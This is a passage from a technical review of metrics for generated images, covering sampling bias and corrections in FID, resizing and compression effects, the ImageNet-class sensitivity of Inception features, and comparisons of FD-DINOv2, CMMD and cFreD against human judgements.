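The proofs assume that the features are Gaussian, that the evaluator knows the reference mean and covariance exactly, and that the variances and the distance between the means stay below fixed limits. Image features aren't Gaussian, so experiments have to show whether the methods work in practice. Chen and colleagues generated 550,000 images with each of their seven ImageNet models. Since nobody knows a model's true FID, they used an RTD estimate from 300,000 of the images as the reference value. They then took separate, smaller samples and measured how far each method's estimates were from that value.

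| Generated images | Ordinary FID | FID∞ | VALE (second-order) | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.588 | 0.211 | 0.137 | 101.592 |
| 20,000 | 1.724 | 0.159 | 0.107 | 0.490 |
| 30,000 | 1.107 | 0.144 | 0.108 | 0.149 |
| 50,000 | 0.629 | 0.135 | 0.105 | 0.079 |

RTD was the most accurate method at 50,000 images but failed completely at 10,000, because its initial estimate of the covariance was too poor. VALE was about as accurate with 10,000 images as FID∞ was with 50,000. The reference value came from RTD, which could have favoured it, but RTD also had the lowest error at 50,000 images when the reference came from FID∞ or the ordinary FID. With DINOv2 features, second-order VALE did slightly better than RTD. The ordinary FD-DINOv2 had an average error of 6.9 at 50,000 images, for models whose corrected scores ranged from 40 to 211.

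Extrapolation can also overcorrect. In a simulation with 5,000 Gaussian features, 100,000 samples and a true distance of 5, the ordinary estimate averaged 37.9 and RTD averaged 4.9. The straight-line extrapolation averaged −9.1, although a squared distance cannot be negative.

The corrections are large compared with the scores researchers now publish. For six of the seven ImageNet models, the RTD estimate from 300,000 images was 0.57 to 0.72 below the published FID. The score of one diffusion model, DDO/EDM2-S, fell from 0.97 to 0.33, which suggests that about two thirds of its published score was sampling bias. The seventh model, the GAN StyleGAN-XL at 64 pixels, rose from 1.51 to 1.94. Removing sampling bias should lower a score, so the two evaluations probably differed in some other way. Models that generate images of the same resolution kept their order after correction.

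### Resizing

Evaluations often differ in how their software resizes images. Inception-v3 takes images of 299 × 299 pixels, so the software has to shrink larger images and enlarge smaller ones. Shrinking an image by keeping only every third or fourth pixel causes aliasing, in which fine detail such as hair turns into jagged edges and false patterns. The standard remedy is to blur the image first, using more blur for greater reductions in size.

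Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that the image library PIL adjusted the blur in this way, whereas the resizing functions in widely used PyTorch and TensorFlow implementations of FID did not. They measured the effect on FFHQ, a set of 1,024-pixel photographs of faces, and on faces from StyleGAN2, a GAN trained on FFHQ. The table gives three FIDs for each resizing function:

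| Resizing function | Real faces against the same faces resized with PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2 faces against real faces resized with PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2 and real faces resized the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no blur | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

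In the first column of scores, both sets contain the same photographs, but the PyTorch and TensorFlow functions produce an FID of more than 4. The second column covers the case where one group publishes its reference statistics and another resizes its generated images with different software. In this case, the score for the same StyleGAN2 generator rises from 2.98 to 7.45.

Resizing the real and generated images with the same function removes most of the problem, but functions that cause aliasing still give slightly lower scores for FFHQ, and the gap can be much larger on other data. For MetFaces, a set of faces from works of art, StyleGAN2 scored 65.32 with PIL bicubic and 57.46 with PyTorch. Parmar and colleagues take this to mean that proper resizing makes FID more sensitive to differences between real and generated images. That is plausible, because aliasing corrupts details that might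 differ between the two sets.

The choice of function can also change which model looks best. Parmar and colleagues found this when they compared training checkpoints of an image-translation model, and StyleGAN2 models trained with different methods on 2,000 faces.

Researchers often shrink the training images as well, to reduce the computation needed for training. Parmar and colleagues reduced FFHQ to 256 pixels with four different functions, trained StyleGAN2 three times on each version, and used PIL bicubic for every evaluation. The average FID was 6.21 for training images shrunk with PIL bicubic, 5.13 for PyTorch, 5.08 for TensorFlow and 4.82 for nearest pixel. Each model had to imitate a different version of the data, so these scores do not show that aliasing improves a generator. Parmar and colleagues suspect that the versions with less original detail were easier to imitate.

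### Compression

JPEG compression discards detail that people rarely notice, but Inception features respond to the loss. Parmar and colleagues saved real FFHQ faces at 256 pixels as JPEGs at quality 75, PIL's default, and compared them with lossless copies. The FID was about 21, whereas recent methods typically differed from each other by less than 1. StyleGAN2 scores about 3 on this dataset, so by FID its generated faces are much closer to the originals than the compressed photographs are. Parmar and colleagues describe the compressed and original photographs as perceptually indistinguishable. They did not test this with human viewers, but the sample images and a standard measure of pixel error support the claim.

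Compressing generated images can also lower their FID. The photographs in LSUN Churches, a dataset of church exteriors, are JPEGs of quality 75. Parmar and colleagues measured an FID of 4.00 for a StyleGAN2 model trained on these photographs when they saved its images without loss. Saving the images as JPEGs lowered the FID, to a minimum of 3.48 at quality 87, because it added traces of compression that the real photographs also had. Quality 87 is milder compression than the photographs had, which suggests that the generator had already learned to imitate some of the traces.

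Some processing steps matter less. Rounding a generator's output to the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file changed FID by less than 0.01.

### What a paper must state

A paper's FID can be compared with another only if the paper states how many generated images it used and which real images, and how many, supplied the reference statistics. If it corrects for sample size, it should name the method and also give the uncorrected score. It must also give the resolution and file format of both sets of images, the resizing function used at every step (including the preparation of the training data), and the software and version that computed the score. Parmar and colleagues' clean-fid library standardizes the resizing method and supplies reference statistics for common datasets, so naming the library and its settings covers several of these details. Repeating the evaluation with new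 random samples and reporting the spread of scores would show whether a small lead is larger than chance would produce.

A reader can roughly correct for a difference in sample size because the bias falls as 1/n. No similar correction exists for resizing or compression, so comparing two papers that processed their images differently requires evaluating both sets again with the same processing.

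## What Inception features respond to

Even with plenty of images and identical file processing, FID registers only differences that change the features of Inception-v3. Its developers trained it on about a million ImageNet photographs, most with one prominent object, to assign each to one of 1,000 classes. Using it for FID assumes that features useful for this task also capture what people notice in an image. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) tested that assumption and found that FID can fall by more than half with no clear improvement in the images.

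### From features to class scores

Near its output, Inception-v3 has 2,048 feature maps, each an 8 × 8 grid laid over the image. The last pooling layer averages each map into one number, which discards the position of whatever activated it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues point out that feature spaces known to match human perception keep positions and have about six million dimensions. That is too many to estimate a covariance from a realistic number of images.

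From the 2,048 averages, f, the network computes a score for each class c:

z_c = w_c · f + b_c

Here w_c is a list of 2,048 learned weights and b_c is a constant. The softmax function then turns the 1,000 scores into probabilities. Training therefore favored features that carry information about the class, and did nothing to encourage the network to preserve other information.

Inception computes its class scores from a feature vector x as Wx + b, where W is the weight matrix and b is the bias vector. If the features have mean μ and covariance Σ, the scores have mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ. Two sets of images with the same feature mean and covariance therefore have the same mean and covariance of class scores. To reach an FID of 0, a generator must match the real images' average score for each ImageNet class and how those scores vary together, even for classes unrelated to the dataset.

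The reverse does not follow from the algebra, because mapping 2,048 features to 1,000 class scores leaves at least 1,048 directions in which the features can change without affecting any score. In practice, these directions seem to matter little. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues computed the Fréchet distance from features and from class scores for successive snapshots of a StyleGAN2 model in training, and the two distances were almost perfectly correlated. They caution that this might not hold for other architectures.

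The Inception-v3 weights also differ between TensorFlow and PyTorch. The same StyleGAN2 face generator had an FID of 5.30 with the TensorFlow weights and 3.69 with the PyTorch weights.

### Seat belts and bow ties

ImageNet has no class for people or faces. To see which parts of a generated face affect FID, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues adapted Grad-CAM, a method for locating the image regions that most influence a classifier's decision. FID needs a large set of images, so they computed the statistics of 49,999 generated images and added one more. They calculated how sensitive the resulting FID was to each cell of the new image's feature maps, weighted the more sensitive maps more heavily, and summed them into a heatmap.

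For StyleGAN2 faces trained on FFHQ, the image regions FID was most sensitive to were typically outside the face. They coincided with the object in Inception's top predicted class, such as a bow tie, a seat belt or a graduation cap. The same was true of the average over 50,000 faces. The regions matched the subject better for generated cats, since ImageNet has several cat classes, but background objects such as washbasins still affected the score.

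Such heatmaps can be misleading, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues checked them by splitting each image's pixels into a sensitive half and an insensitive half and adding noise to one of them. FID rose more when the noise was in the sensitive half. Stein and colleagues later repeated the heatmaps and again found that FID depended mainly on regions outside the face. They saw similar behaviour in ConvNeXt, a more modern classifier trained on more classes, which suggests that the cause is training on class labels rather than Inception's age.

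### Lowering FID by selecting images

If FID depends heavily on class evidence, selecting generated images so that their predicted classes match those of real images should lower it. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues counted how many of 50,000 real images Inception assigned to each class, then selected generated images to match those counts. This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets.

They then selected images more aggressively, by giving each of 250,000 generated images (25,000 for the smallest dataset) a weight and adjusting the weights to minimise the FID of the weighted set. They drew 50,000 images at random from this set, with repeats allowed, using the weights as probabilities. The generator stayed the same. The last two columns of the table give the Fréchet distance in features from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions.

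| Dataset | FID, random images | FID, class counts matched | FID, weighted selection | CLIP distance, random images | CLIP distance, weighted selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ (faces) | 5.30 | 4.70 | 1.78 | 2.76 | 2.64 |
| LSUN Cat | 8.25 | 7.37 | 3.05 | 8.94 | 7.98 |
| LSUN Car | 5.65 | 5.17 | 2.11 | 7.75 | 7.33 |
| LSUN Places | 12.96 | 11.76 | 3.59 | 16.35 | 14.54 |
| AFHQ-v2 Dog | 10.25 | 9.39 | 5.92 | 4.25 | 4.04 |

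Kynkäänniemi and colleagues saw no clear improvement in the selected faces, although a fall from 5.30 to 1.78 would normally count as a major advance. The 10% of images with the largest weights and the 10% with the smallest both contained realistic and visibly flawed faces in roughly equal proportions.

The comparison had no human raters and used other encoders as a check. On FFHQ, where FID fell by 66%, the distance fell by 37% with ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier. It fell by 13% with SwAV, which was trained on ImageNet photographs without their labels, and by only 4% with CLIP. The CLIP distance fell by as much as 11% on other datasets, so the selection may have improved those sets a little, but far less than the drop in FID suggests.

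A further experiment linked the effect to the most probable classes. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced each image's class probabilities with a list marking only its N most probable classes, then chose the weights to match these lists between real and generated images. FID fell steeply even for small N, while the CLIP distance hardly changed. Using N classes from the middle of each image's ranking instead lowered FID much less.

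These experiments were designed to find a weakness in FID. They show how far it can fall without a visible improvement, but not how misleading it is for a generator that hasn't been tuned this way.

### GANs that learn from ImageNet features

Some generators may exploit the weakness by accident. In a Projected GAN, the discriminator compares real and generated images using features from a pretrained network, usually an ImageNet classifier. The generator therefore learns to reproduce features similar to those used to compute FID.

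Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trained such a model, Projected FastGAN, on FFHQ and compared it with a StyleGAN2 model that had about the same FID and recall. Projected FastGAN's faces were distorted much more often, and its CLIP distance was significantly worse. Projected GAN's own developers similarly found in a preference study that its faces tended to be less realistic and less varied than StyleGAN2's, despite a much better FID.

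Later results are consistent with this. In the *BRICS* (2023) comparison, Projected GAN had the best FID and Inception Score of the reported methods but the worst CLIP distance. Human data from Stein and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Projected GAN and another GAN, InsGen, both had an FID of 3.46 on FFHQ, but the human error rate was 12.0% for Projected GAN and 25.5% for InsGen.

ImageNet pretraining may still be a good way to build a generator, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues recommend confirming any resulting improvement in FID with an encoder that was not trained on ImageNet. They suspect similar problems arise when developers use an ImageNet classifier to filter training data or guide sampling.

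### Damaged images with better scores

The mismatch with ImageNet is worse for text-to-image models, because their prompts go far beyond its 1,000 kinds of object. In *Rethinking FID*, Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024) tested FID on two such models, Muse and Stable Diffusion, using captioned photographs of everyday scenes from the COCO dataset as the reference set.

Heusel and colleagues showed in 2017 that FID rises with simple damage such as blur and pixel noise. Jayasumana and colleagues tested subtler damage. They encoded Muse's images with VQGAN, a network that represents an image as a grid of discrete codes, replaced each code with a random one with probability p, and decoded the result. At p = 0.2 the images were clearly worse, but their FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. The same happened with images from Stable Diffusion. When they distorted COCO photographs and compared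 them with the clean originals, FID again fell over the first few levels of distortion.

FID also got worse at some steps as models refined their images. Muse's images improved visibly over its refinement steps while their FID got worse. With Stable Diffusion, FID improved through the early steps, where there is a lot of noise to remove, but got worse over the last two of 100 steps.

To check this against human judgement, Jayasumana and colleagues compared the full Muse model with a version they stopped early, at step 20 of 24 in the base model and step 3 of 8 in the model that increases the resolution. Both versions generated images for the same 1,633 prompts from the same random seeds, so each pair had similar content. Three raters chose the better-looking image in each pair, and a version won the pair if at least two preferred its image. CMMD, in the last column, is Jayasumana and colleagues'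 proposed replacement for FID.

| Version | Comparisons won | FID | FID∞ | KID | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Muse | 92.5% | 21.40 | 20.16 | 0.0105 | 0.721 |
| Muse stopped early | 6.9% | 18.42 | 17.19 | 0.0080 | 0.951 |

The raters agreed with each other almost perfectly, so there is little doubt about which version looked better. This is a clear counterexample, but it compares only two versions of one model, so it can't be used to estimate how often FID is wrong. The raters also saw images generated from PartiPrompts, a set of test prompts, while the scores were computed on images generated from COCO captions.

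### CMMD and the two complaints about FID

CMMD replaces FID's Inception encoder with a large version of CLIP, trained on 400 million captioned images, and replaces the Fréchet distance with the squared maximum mean discrepancy, using a Gaussian kernel. Jayasumana and colleagues set the kernel's width σ to 10 and multiply the result by 1,000 to make it easier to read. In their tests, CMMD worsened steadily with the VQGAN distortions and improved steadily over the refinement steps. It was also stable with far fewer images than the 20,000 or more that FID needed. Computing the distance for 30,000 feature vectors took 0.07 seconds, compared with 7 seconds for the Fréchet distance.

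One criticism of FID is that Inception was trained on too few images and classes to represent modern generated pictures. Another is that FID fits a Gaussian to Inception features, which are not Gaussian. Three standard statistical tests on 30,000 COCO images rejected a Gaussian distribution with p-values of practically zero, and CLIP features failed the same tests. With that many images, however, such tests detect even small departures from a Gaussian, so the p-values do not show whether the departure is large enough to change a ranking.

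CMMD changes both the encoder and the distance, so its good results cannot show which complaint matters more. The other metrics in the table help to separate the two. KID, which makes no Gaussian assumption, and FID∞, which corrects for sample size, also gave a better score to the version of Muse that people disliked.

The selection experiment by Kynkäänniemi and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They chose the weights only to lower FID, but on FFHQ this also lowered KID by 87.5% and a Gaussian-kernel distance on Inception features by 88.1%. In principle, a Gaussian kernel detects any difference between two feature distributions, but it can't recover information that the features lack. Stein and colleagues also found that Fréchet and kernel distances agree closely in the same encoder. Together, these results suggest that Inception was the main problem in these cases and FID's Gaussian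 fit a minor one.

CMMD may also be less sensitive to the shape of a distribution than one would expect from its kernel. When σ is large compared with the distances between features, the kernel is close to 1 − |x − y|²/2σ², and the discrepancy reduces to |μr − μg|²/σ², which compares only the means. Users of CLIP often rescale its features to length 1, so that no two are more than 2 apart. With σ = 10, the kernel then never falls below 0.98, so CMMD would compare little more than the two means and would give less weight to lost variety than FID does.

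Later work has found limits in CLIP too. *Gram-MMD* (2026) proposes a metric that responds to texture and tests it on KADID-10k, a set of 81 photographs with 25 kinds of distortion at five strengths, all rated by people. The new metric followed the ratings more closely than CMMD did. In a separate test on driving scenes, CMMD could fail to distinguish computer-generated images from real ones, which *Gram-MMD* attributes to CLIP's emphasis on what a picture shows. For medical images, *M3-Score* (2026) notes that CLIP, like Inception, learned from natural images, and that FID is still the metric reported most often in that field.

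### Where FID does follow human judgement

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues themselves defend FID for some purposes. They say that large values reliably indicate failed training, that FID is highly dependable for monitoring a training run, and that FID improvements from small changes in settings generally correspond to better images. They consider it unreliable mainly for comparing models with very different architectures or training methods. Part of this defence is expert opinion more than measurement, since it rests on conversations with people who had trained more than 10,000 generative models between them.

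A small experiment on faces supports the claim about training runs. In *Beyond FID*, Nierula, Melnik and colleagues (2026) trained one GAN, CGS-GAN, on a cleaned version of FFHQ and saved 24 checkpoints with FIDs from 20.84 down to 4.68. Twenty participants each saw 720 real photographs and 30 generated faces from each checkpoint. Each image appeared for 350 milliseconds, and participants answered "real" or "fake".

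As FID fell, participants generally judged more faces to be real. In the fitted model, each additional point of FID reduced the odds of a "real" answer by about 27%. Participants also recognised fakes faster at higher FIDs, which suggests they were more confident. But they often disagreed about individual images, especially the better ones. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was only 0.30.

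Nierula and colleagues also conclude that FID has blind spots for glasses and skin texture. They examined images on which FID and the participants disagreed, and found badly drawn glasses on faces from low-FID checkpoints and convincing glasses on faces from high-FID ones. This is weak evidence, because FID is calculated for a whole checkpoint, so a good face and a bad face from the same checkpoint have the same FID, whatever Inception responds to. A better test would compare the FIDs of two sets of faces that differed only in how well the glasses were drawn.

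The study also used generated faces from only one model, and both FID and realism improved as that model trained. The result supports using FID to follow a training run, but it doesn't show that FID can rank different generators.

The best evidence in FID's favour comes from CIFAR-10. Stein and colleagues measured both FID and human error rate for 13 generators trained on it, and their figures give a Pearson correlation of about −0.96. The correlation is still about −0.87 among the eight generators with an FID below 5, so the very poor models don't account for all of it. CIFAR-10's classes are ordinary animals and vehicles, much like many of ImageNet's. This may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because they found no strong correlation on ImageNet itself.

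## DINOv2 features and the test against human judges

DINOv2 learned without class labels, so its training did not push it to discard information that doesn't help distinguish ImageNet's classes. Stein and colleagues argue that DINOv2 should replace Inception in every metric for generated images, based on a large experiment in which people judged images from 41 generators. FD-DINOv2 agreed with those judgements far better than FID did on ImageNet and bedroom photographs, but neither score agreed closely with them on faces.

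### Training without labels

Researchers at Meta trained DINOv2 by self-distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the output of another, the teacher. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's recent weights. In each step, the two networks receive different views of the same photograph, such as two crops with altered colours, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its output closer to the teacher's. The student can match the teacher only by encoding what the two views have in common, which tends to be the objects and their arrangement rather than the exact pixels. The student also learns to predict the teacher's features for hidden patches of an image, which encourages it to represent local detail.

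DINOv2's training set contained 142 million images. Its makers combined common datasets for classification, segmentation, depth estimation and retrieval with images from the internet. Chefer, Esser and colleagues (2026) note in *Self-Supervised Flow Matching for Scalable Multi-Modal Synthesis* that ImageNet is heavily represented in this set. DINOv2 is therefore not independent of ImageNet, although it learned from the images without their labels.

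### From DINOv2 to a score

FD-DINOv2 uses the ViT-L/14 version of DINOv2, a large vision transformer. The network cuts an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, combines information across all the patches through a stack of layers, and produces 1,024 numbers that summarise the whole image. The score is the Fréchet distance between these numbers for 50,000 training images and those for 50,000 generated images.

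On ImageNet, Stein and colleagues measured an FD-DINOv2 of 21 for real validation photographs, 79 for the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 and 401 for BigGAN, an older GAN. They also found that the score stabilizes with fewer images than FID. For DiT-XL/2, 20,000 images with DINOv2 gave the same relative error as 50,000 with Inception. They still recommend using 50,000, for consistency with FID.

Stein and colleagues chose ViT-L/14 as a compromise between quality and computing time. The smallest DINOv2 network agreed less well with human judges, while the three larger ones gave similar results. On one graphics card, computing features for 50,000 images took about 4 minutes with the second-smallest network, 15 minutes with ViT-L/14 and 85 minutes with the largest. They suggest using the second-smallest network to track a model during development and ViT-L/14 for published scores.

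### 207,000 judgements

Stein and colleagues collected 100,000 images each from most of the 41 generators. Thirteen generators were trained on CIFAR-10, eleven on ImageNet, nine on the FFHQ faces and eight on LSUN-Bedroom, a set of bedroom photographs. None was trained on images from outside its dataset. All images were 256 pixels wide, except the tiny CIFAR-10 ones.

The 1,036 paid participants each judged images from a single generator, knowing that exactly half of the images would be real. After 40 practice images, each person saw 100 real and 100 generated images in random order, with no time limit. They answered "real" or "fake" for each image and then saw the correct answer. At least 25 people judged each generator. The experiment collected more than 207,000 answers and was the largest of its kind at the time.

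Salimans and colleagues had found that feedback can teach people what to look for. Stein and colleagues wanted participants to be as accurate as possible, and they gave everyone the same practice and feedback. In preliminary tests, error rates did not differ significantly between the first and second halves of the 200 trials, so most of the learning had probably happened during practice.

They then computed 17 metrics, using nine encoders where the metric allowed a choice. The table shows the human error rate for the most convincing diffusion model and GAN in each dataset. An error rate of 50% would mean that people were guessing. The last two columns give the Pearson correlation between each score and the human error rate, calculated from the published results for each model. A good score should have a correlation close to −1.

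| Dataset | Generators | Best diffusion model | Best GAN | Correlation, FID | Correlation, FD-DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 13 | 43.7% | 39.9% | −0.96 | −0.98 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 33.0% | 21.2% | +0.37 | −0.77 |
| LSUN-Bedroom | 8 | 38.7% | 21.7% | −0.13 | −0.92 |
| FFHQ | 9 | 18.6% | 29.9% | −0.60 | −0.45 |

Diffusion models as a group had significantly higher human error rates than GANs on every dataset except FFHQ, but FID often ranked GANs higher. On ImageNet, people misclassified 30.9% of images in the test of LDM, a diffusion model, and 15.3% in the test of StyleGAN-XL, a GAN. StyleGAN-XL nevertheless had the better (lower) FID, at 2.91 compared with 4.29 for LDM. FD-DINOv2 matched the human ranking, at 112 for LDM and 215 for StyleGAN-XL.

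FID's positive correlation on ImageNet comes from one unusual model, a version of DiT-XL/2 with strong guidance, which had the highest human error rate and the worst FID. Without it, the correlation is −0.03 for FID and −0.75 for FD-DINOv2. FID then has essentially no linear relationship with human judgement, which is still a poor result, but it no longer tends to give better scores to less realistic models.

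### The exception of faces

On FFHQ, GANs, diffusion models and transformer-based models did not differ significantly, and all three did better than the one variational autoencoder, an older type of generator that tends to produce blurry images. The most convincing model was StyleNAT, a GAN, with an error rate of 29.9%.

This is weak evidence that GANs match diffusion models on faces, because LDM was the only diffusion model in the comparison. Stein and colleagues also could not reproduce LDM's published FID of 4.98. Their images scored 8.11, so they may have been worse than what the model can produce.

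With so few models, neither FID nor FD-DINOv2 has a statistically significant correlation with human judgement on FFHQ faces, whether or not the autoencoder is included. FID has the stronger correlation when the autoencoder is included, but most of that correlation comes from the autoencoder, which had an FID of 34.88 while every other model was below 10. Without it, the correlations are −0.24 for FID and −0.33 for FD-DINOv2.

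FD-DINOv2 clearly misranks some models. It scores StyleGAN-XL (240) better than the GAN InsGen (436), although InsGen had the second-highest human error rate, 25.5%, compared with 16.0% for StyleGAN-XL. However, it ranks InsGen ahead of Projected GAN (436 to 592), as people did, whereas the two have the same FID.

### Other encoders

CLIP also agreed with the human judges much better than Inception did, and so did MAE, a network that learns by filling in hidden parts of images. The improvement across three quite different networks strengthens the case against Inception but weakens the case for DINOv2 in particular.

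SwAV also learned without labels but agreed relatively poorly with people, so the lack of labels does not fully explain the improvement. The amount of training data does not explain it either, because MAE and SwAV learned from the same ImageNet photographs. DreamSim, which combines three networks tuned on human judgements of image similarity, did well except on ImageNet. Tuning a network on similarity judgements is apparently not enough to make it predict which pictures people find realistic.

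Stein and colleagues preferred DINOv2 partly because of heatmaps showing which regions of an image affect the Fréchet distance. CLIP's heatmaps highlighted a few main objects, such as the eyes and lips in a face or the bed in a bedroom. MAE's highlighted textures and shapes across the image and gave less weight to the main object. DINOv2's usually covered the overall structure while still highlighting important objects, which Stein and colleagues considered the best balance. The preference is reasonable, but it rests on their own view of which parts of an image should affect an encoder's features.

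### Could diversity or rarity explain the disagreement?

Participants judged single images, whereas FID also depends on variety. A GAN with more varied images could therefore rightly get a better FID than a diffusion model with more realistic ones. To check for this, Stein and colleagues used the Vendi score, which estimates how many different images a set effectively contains. The evaluator computes the similarity of every pair of images, divides the resulting matrix by the number of images, and finds its eigenvalues λ. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). For a hundred images, it ranges from 1 if they are all identical to 100 if they are completely dissimilar.

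Stein and colleagues computed the score separately for each ImageNet class, using DINOv2 features. In the clearest case, GigaGAN had a better FID than five of the six diffusion models, although its human error rate was lower than any of theirs. Its diversity was also much further from the training data's than that of most diffusion models, so greater diversity cannot explain its good FID.

A weakness of this argument is that its measure of diversity relies on DINOv2, the encoder Stein and colleagues are defending. If DINOv2's features did not capture some kind of variety in GigaGAN's images, the Vendi score would not reflect it either.

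People may also mistake unusual images for fakes, which would penalise a generator for reproducing rare parts of the data. Stein and colleagues tested this on 2,000 real images from each dataset. About 13 people had judged each image. The researchers compared the share of people who called an image fake with its rarity score, which is higher for images in sparsely populated parts of feature space. With DINOv2 features, the correlation was 0.01 on ImageNet, −0.02 on FFHQ, 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and 0.10 on LSUN-Bedroom.

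The bedroom dataset contained some computer-rendered scenes, which people had reasonably called fake. Removing the 6% of images that people most often called fake reduced the correlation from 0.10 to 0.02. Removing images based on people's answers would tend to weaken any correlation, so the drop is weak evidence, but 0.10 was already too small to matter. The largest correlation was 0.28, for CIFAR-10 with Inception features, and it was still 0.22 after the same step. Rarity may therefore have had some effect on CIFAR-10, but FID matched human judgement on that dataset anyway.

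### Strong guidance

The two versions of DiT-XL/2, the same trained network at guidance scales of 1.5 and 4, show why agreement with human judges should not be perfect.

| Guidance scale | Human error rate | Vendi score per class | FD-DINOv2 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 28.6% | 14.17 | 79.36 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 33.0% | 5.61 | 99.16 | 17.24 |

For comparison, the training images had a Vendi score of 15.93. Stronger guidance made individual images more convincing but removed most of the variety within each class. People judging one image at a time could not see this loss, but it changed the covariance of the features, so FD-DINOv2 got worse.

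FD-DINOv2 got worse by only 25%, while FID rose to about six times its earlier value. Even at a guidance scale of 4, DiT-XL/2 had a better FD-DINOv2 than every other model in the ImageNet comparison. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that FD-DINOv2 emphasizes fidelity more than diversity. The human test measures only fidelity, so part of FD-DINOv2's advantage over FID in the correlations may come from this emphasis rather than from measuring both qualities better.

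### How strong the evidence is

Stein and colleagues compared nine encoders on one collection of human judgements and recommended an encoder that did well on it. They also used the ImageNet judgements to choose the size of the DINOv2 network. Choosing the best of several options on a small set of generators tends to exaggerate how good the chosen option is. A fair estimate would need new generators and new judges. This selection effect can hardly explain the whole gap between correlations of −0.13 and −0.92 on LSUN-Bedroom, but it could easily explain small differences between DINOv2, CLIP and MAE.

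The choice of generator settings may have put FID at a disadvantage. For each model except the strongly guided DiT-XL/2, Stein and colleagues used the checkpoint and settings with the lowest FID. If developers have tuned every model for a low FID, the remaining differences in FID are smaller and less informative about quality. Nobody had tuned these models for FD-DINOv2. FID might do better in a comparison that includes less carefully tuned models, such as the checkpoints of a training run.

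Much of the ImageNet correlation comes from the gap between the diffusion models, which mostly had low FD-DINOv2 scores and high human error rates, and the other models. The correlation is −0.42 among the six diffusion models alone and −0.15 among the other five models. These groups are too small for precise estimates, but the results give little support for using FD-DINOv2 to choose between two good diffusion models on ImageNet. Agreement was better on the bedroom images, where FD-DINOv2 ranked the three diffusion models in the same order as people did, and also the three GANs. FID also ranked the diffusion models correctly, but StyleGAN had the worst FID of the three GANs even though people found it the most realistic of them.

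### A reanalysis that favours Inception

In *Anomaly Score*, Hwang, Lee and Lee (2023) used the same human data and found a stronger correlation for FID (−0.71) than for FD-DINOv2 (−0.54). They pooled 31 generators trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or FFHQ and used 10,000 images from each. They left out LSUN-Bedroom, where FD-DINOv2 has its largest advantage, and the strongly guided DiT-XL/2.

Pooling the datasets is a problem because fakes are harder to recognise in some than in others. BigGAN on CIFAR-10 has an FD-DINOv2 of 327 and a human error rate of 38.7%, while the diffusion model ADMG-ADMU on ImageNet has an FD-DINOv2 of 111 and an error rate of 26.9%. BigGAN's images are only 32 pixels wide and give people much less to examine, so its higher error rate does not show that it is the better generator. A score that ranked the models perfectly within each dataset could still correlate weakly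 with human error rates across the combined datasets.

Sample size also matters. For the same 31 models, Stein and colleagues' scores from 50,000 images give nearly equal pooled correlations, −0.56 for FID and −0.52 for FD-DINOv2. The reanalysis is therefore not good evidence that Inception is the better encoder. Hwang and colleagues do not draw that conclusion either, and they use DINOv2 for their main comparison because FID did poorly on ImageNet.

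Their own metric, the anomaly score, measures how an encoder's features react when the image changes slightly. They add noise to an image in small steps and record how sharply the path of its features bends. They also measure how far a tiny change to the pixels can move the features. Features of generated images tend to follow straighter paths and to move further. The score is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of these two measurements for real and generated images.

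With DINOv2 as the encoder, the metric's pooled correlation with human error was −0.81. On FFHQ, a version with a different encoder reached −0.56, compared with −0.38 for FD-DINOv2 in the same analysis, so the metric may capture something about faces that the Fréchet distance misses. But its best reported result on ImageNet is −0.30, much weaker than the −0.75 for FD-DINOv2 on the same ten models, based on Stein and colleagues' figures.

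### Prompts and the conditional Fréchet distance

People also judge text-to-image models on whether each image fits its prompt, which FID and FD-DINOv2 do not measure. If a model drew a cat for every dog prompt and a dog for every cat prompt, its images as a set could still match the real ones perfectly.

Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, address this with a metric called cFreD, which adapts a formula that other researchers had proposed for image-to-image models. It compares the distributions of real and generated image features for a given prompt x, and averages the result over prompts:

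cFreD = E[ |μr|x − μg|x|² + Tr(Σr|x + Σg|x − 2(Σr|x^½ Σg|x Σr|x^½)^½) ]

Here μr|x and Σr|x are the mean and covariance of the real features given the prompt, and μg|x and Σg|x are those of the generated features. Most prompts have only one real image, which is too few to estimate a separate covariance for each prompt. The method therefore assumes that image and prompt features are jointly Gaussian. The mean for a prompt is then a linear function of the prompt's features, and the covariance is the same for every prompt, so the evaluator can estimate both from the whole dataset.

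Suppose one prompt feature is +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and one image feature is +1 for a picture of a dog and −1 for a picture of a cat. The model that swaps the two animals produces as many +1s and −1s as the real data, so its ordinary Fréchet distance is 0. But for the prompt "dog", the real mean is +1 and the generated mean is −1, and for "cat" the signs are reversed. The squared difference is 4 for both prompts, so cFreD is 4.

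In the final version of *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2026), Koo and colleagues compared several metrics with human preferences on three benchmarks. The table gives the share of model pairs that each metric ranked in the same order as people did. Random guessing would give 50%. The Parti-Prompts shares are calculated from the rankings listed in the paper.

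| Benchmark | Image sources compared | Reference images | FID | FD-DINOv2 | cFreD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | 10 | the image people preferred for each prompt | 86.7% | 86.7% | 91.1% |
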